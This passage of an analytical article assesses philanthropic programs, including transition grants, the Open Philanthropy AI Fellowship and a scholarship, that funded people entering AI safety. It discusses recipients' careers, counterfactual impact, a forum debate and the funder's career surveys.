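### Delay and drift

Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how long each route would take or how many people would drop out. This comparison is an inference from the programs' terms.

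Most transition grants lasted less than a year, so a recipient could be in a relevant job within a year or two. Degrees took longer, although AI Fellows, as PhD students, could do useful research almost immediately. They would need many more years to run a laboratory or advise their own students.

It is still too early to judge the scholarship by its recipients' careers, because most had to finish a first degree before they could start work. Those who entered university in 2022 would normally have graduated in 2025 from a three-year British course, or in 2026 from an American one. The last recipients entered in 2024 and will finish in 2027 or 2028, and some will then go to graduate school.

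The delay before a student can start work matters more if the danger from advanced AI is close. Someone who expects the crucial decisions about AI to be made within a few years has a strong reason to fund an engineer who can start next spring over a student who will graduate in four years.

The scholarship probably also carried the highest risk that recipients would end up in other careers. Its applicants were typically still at school, and graduates of the universities on its list have many well-paid alternatives. Even committed students can come close to taking one. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, discovered effective altruism at 14 and joined its student group at Cambridge. He still nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before trying AI safety internships, according to the account he gave Asya Bergal of the capacity-building team,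 which she published in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026).

AI Fellows were unlikely to leave AI, but there was a greater risk that they would make AI systems more capable without making them safer. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would count that as a loss. Open Philanthropy accepted that risk when it let the fellows choose their own research.

People who applied for transition funding had already settled on a direction, and many were giving up a job to follow it. Their main risk was failing to find a position. A little evidence from a similar funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, suggests that fairly few grantees drift away from relevant work. Someone who spent less than 20 minutes looking up about 18 of its early-career grantees found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work, and could not quickly tell what the other four were doing.

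### Should committed safety students have had more?

An anonymous poster on a forum for effective altruists argued that funders were neglecting PhD students who already wanted to work on AI safety. Funders were supporting narrower groups, including the AI Fellows, young researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. The poster reasoned that the worldwide pool of safety-minded PhD students included these groups and was not much weaker on average, so a general scholarship for that pool should be worth funding too. Students with their own funding could also negotiate for the best supervisor and the most freedom.

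The author proposed up to three scholarships a year and anticipated several objections. A scholarship for students without other funding might attract applicants everyone else had turned down, but the funder could require admission to a top-ten university. Reading about 100 applications would take time, but not much compared with the extra research that three students might do over five years.

A member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff replied that most AI Fellows were not early-career safety researchers. The staff member also objected that a large group can contain a strong small one and still be much weaker on average. The author agreed to set the AI Fellows aside because the case for funding them was apparently quite different. The author still thought that safety-minded PhD students at universities ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth compared well with the remaining groups, but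 supported this only with impressions.

The staff member was right about the AI Fellows, and Open Philanthropy drew the same distinction in its other grants. In 2018, it gave two other AI researchers about $159,000 over two years for their degrees. It said the money was part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers." It did not ask AI Fellows for the same commitment.

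The exchange left open whether a funder gains more by supporting a brilliant researcher who might become interested in safety or a good one who already is. The committed student is less likely to move away from safety, but may well do safety research without the grant, so the grant may make less difference. The staff member chose not to set out the full case for the fellowship, and nobody in the discussion had figures that could settle the question.

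Another commenter doubted that money would give a PhD student much freedom. The commenter believed that good candidates rarely went without funding, and that even a student with a scholarship usually had to work on something that excited the supervisor. The author replied that the scholarships could go to students who chose supervisors interested in safety. If the commenter was right, extra money might have been best spent on something mundane, such as a shorter commute that left more time for research.

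Transition funding could pay for graduate study in machine learning. Coefficient Giving's first example of a suitable applicant was a final-year undergraduate who wanted a master's or PhD in the field in order to do safety research.

### Where the recipients went

All four people profiled by Coefficient Giving moved into work on AI risks after receiving transition funding:

| Recipient | Before the first grant | Since then |
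|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Software engineer at Microsoft | Master's degree at University College London, then two years testing AI models at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Co-founder of a computational biology startup | Intern, then full-time employee, at SecureBio |
| Robi Rahman | Master's student in data science with a background in chemical engineering | Data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI; now in technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
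| Cecil Abungu | Constitutional lawyer | PhD on law and AI at Cambridge, alongside work at ILINA, a program for AI governance research in Africa |

During an internship after the master's degree, Souly co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of attempts to trick language models into giving harmful answers. Cai built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biology software, and now works on evaluations and safeguards used by AI developers and governments.

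Bergal quotes another recipient, Julian Hazell, who went on to work on AI governance at Coefficient Giving itself. Hazell calls a career development grant and a fellowship at GovAI, a research institute, "very important inputs" into that career.

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship announcements describe what the fellows were studying when it chose them, but not what they did afterward. The announcements also show how different the first and last classes were. The table sorts the 18 fellows in those two classes by the main interest in their biographies.

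| Main research interest when chosen | 2018 class | 2022 class |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or the safety of advanced AI | 0 | 8 |
| Reliability, robustness or interpretability | 3 | 2 |
| Other AI research | 4 | 1 |

One or two fellows could go in a different row, but the overall change is clear. In 2018, Ruth Fong was studying how to explain what happens inside neural networks, and Felix Berkenkamp was studying how robots can learn without accidents. Nobody in that class mentioned aligning AI with human values. By 2022, most of the class worked on something close to that, so it was no longer accurate to say that most AI Fellows were not early-career safety researchers.

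Part of the change is due to the funding partner, the Future of Life Institute, whose own fellowships are for AI safety. All five of the 2022 fellows whose costs it shared are among the eight in the top row, along with three of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone. The field had also changed since 2018, and applicants may have learned to describe their work in terms the funder liked.

Most of the 2022 class had encountered AI safety before the fellowship. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Lauro Langosco had already spent time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI or worked with it. For them, the program could mainly help with research they had already chosen. It had more opportunity to change the direction of someone in the 2018 class, but also more chance of having no effect.

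Open Philanthropy does not name recipients in its grant entry for the scholarship, and no scholar is known to have published an account of it. Privacy is a good reason not to name teenagers whose awards depended partly on their families' finances, but without names, outsiders cannot follow their careers.

### What would have happened anyway?

These careers don't show what the recipients would have done without a grant. Coefficient Giving chose the four profiles, and funders tend to choose people who did well. Readers cannot tell whether Souly's path was typical without knowing how many recipients there were and what the others did.

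The AI Fellowship's effect is hard to judge because its recipients were already outstanding. Noam Brown, for example, had built Libratus before receiving any money from Open Philanthropy. Even if every fellow in the 2018 class became a famous professor, that would mostly show that Open Philanthropy could recognize talent.

The most useful evidence comes from recipients who say what they would have done without a grant. Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. Hazell "probably would've eventually" reached AI governance, but credits the grant and the fellowship with making that happen much faster. Abungu would probably have had to take other work to pay for the PhD. In all three cases, the grant seems to have saved the recipient time more than it changed their career direction.

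A grant that only saves someone time can still be worthwhile. Cai estimated that a grant for three to six months saved several months, so the funder got roughly one extra month of work in the field for each month it paid for. That is good value if Cai's work is worth much more than Cai's living expenses, but the effect is far smaller than adding a whole career.

Funding can also reassure and encourage people. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Bergal that an early grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had eased worries about whether working on AI safety was financially responsible. The founder was also encouraged that someone had enough confidence in their ability to risk money on it. Such effects are real, but recipients may find it hard to say how long they would have hesitated without the grant.

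The cost per career change depends on how many recipients would have entered the field without a grant. Suppose a funder gives 20 people $30,000 each and 15 of them enter the intended field. The funder has spent $40,000 for each person who entered. If ten of the 15 would have done so anyway, it has spent $120,000 for each of the five career changes it caused, though the grants may also have saved the other ten some time.

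### What the funder measured

To evaluate its grants, the capacity-building team ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 asking people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents named, unprompted, at least one program or organization the team was funding among their four most important influences. University groups were the most common, at 25 percent, followed by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours at 20 percent.

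Bergal's list of common influences has no separate entry for any of the three programs, although it includes influences named by as few as five of the 329 respondents. Fourteen respondents mentioned Open Philanthropy, but they could have meant a grant, a job or something it had published.

The low count is weak evidence against the programs. They paid far fewer people than a student group or an advice website can reach, so they could have done a lot for each recipient and still barely appeared in the results. The survey also mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, too early to capture the scholarship's effects. A fair comparison would need to weigh the number of careers each program influenced against its cost.

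The survey probably makes capacity-building work in general look more effective than it is. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through organizations that do such work, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had its grantees in mind. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. It has also acknowledged that its survey evidence consists mainly of success stories, which is a more basic limitation. People who started toward this work and then left, whose cases are needed to show how often a program fails, were much less likely to be included.

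Claire explained in 2022 that staff were also deliberately spending less time assessing opportunities and more time creating new ones, including the scholarship and early-career funding. They had come to think that most of what they wanted to fund would meet their standard anyway, so more scrutiny would seldom change a decision. Claire also worried about favoring grants with impressive numbers or credentials. Both reasons are sensible for choosing grants, but the shift left the public with little means of judging the programs later.

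The funder has started to count career changes more explicitly in other grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reviews grants to organizations that help people find high-impact work. For the most common type, career advising and fellowship programs affiliated with effective altruism, staff estimated how many career transitions each program could produce with its budget. They expected about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar across most of the grants, but called the estimates early and uncertain. They also found that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and are considering clearer standards.

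Counting transitions per dollar would be an improvement for individual grants too, but the funder would still have to estimate how many would have happened anyway. It could do this by comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed the bar. The two groups should be fairly similar, so a large difference in their careers a few years later would suggest that the money mattered. But the groups would be small, and some rejected applicants will have found funding elsewhere. The scholarship would be especially hard to study this way, since Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for admissions counseling for some of the students who narrowly missed the bar.
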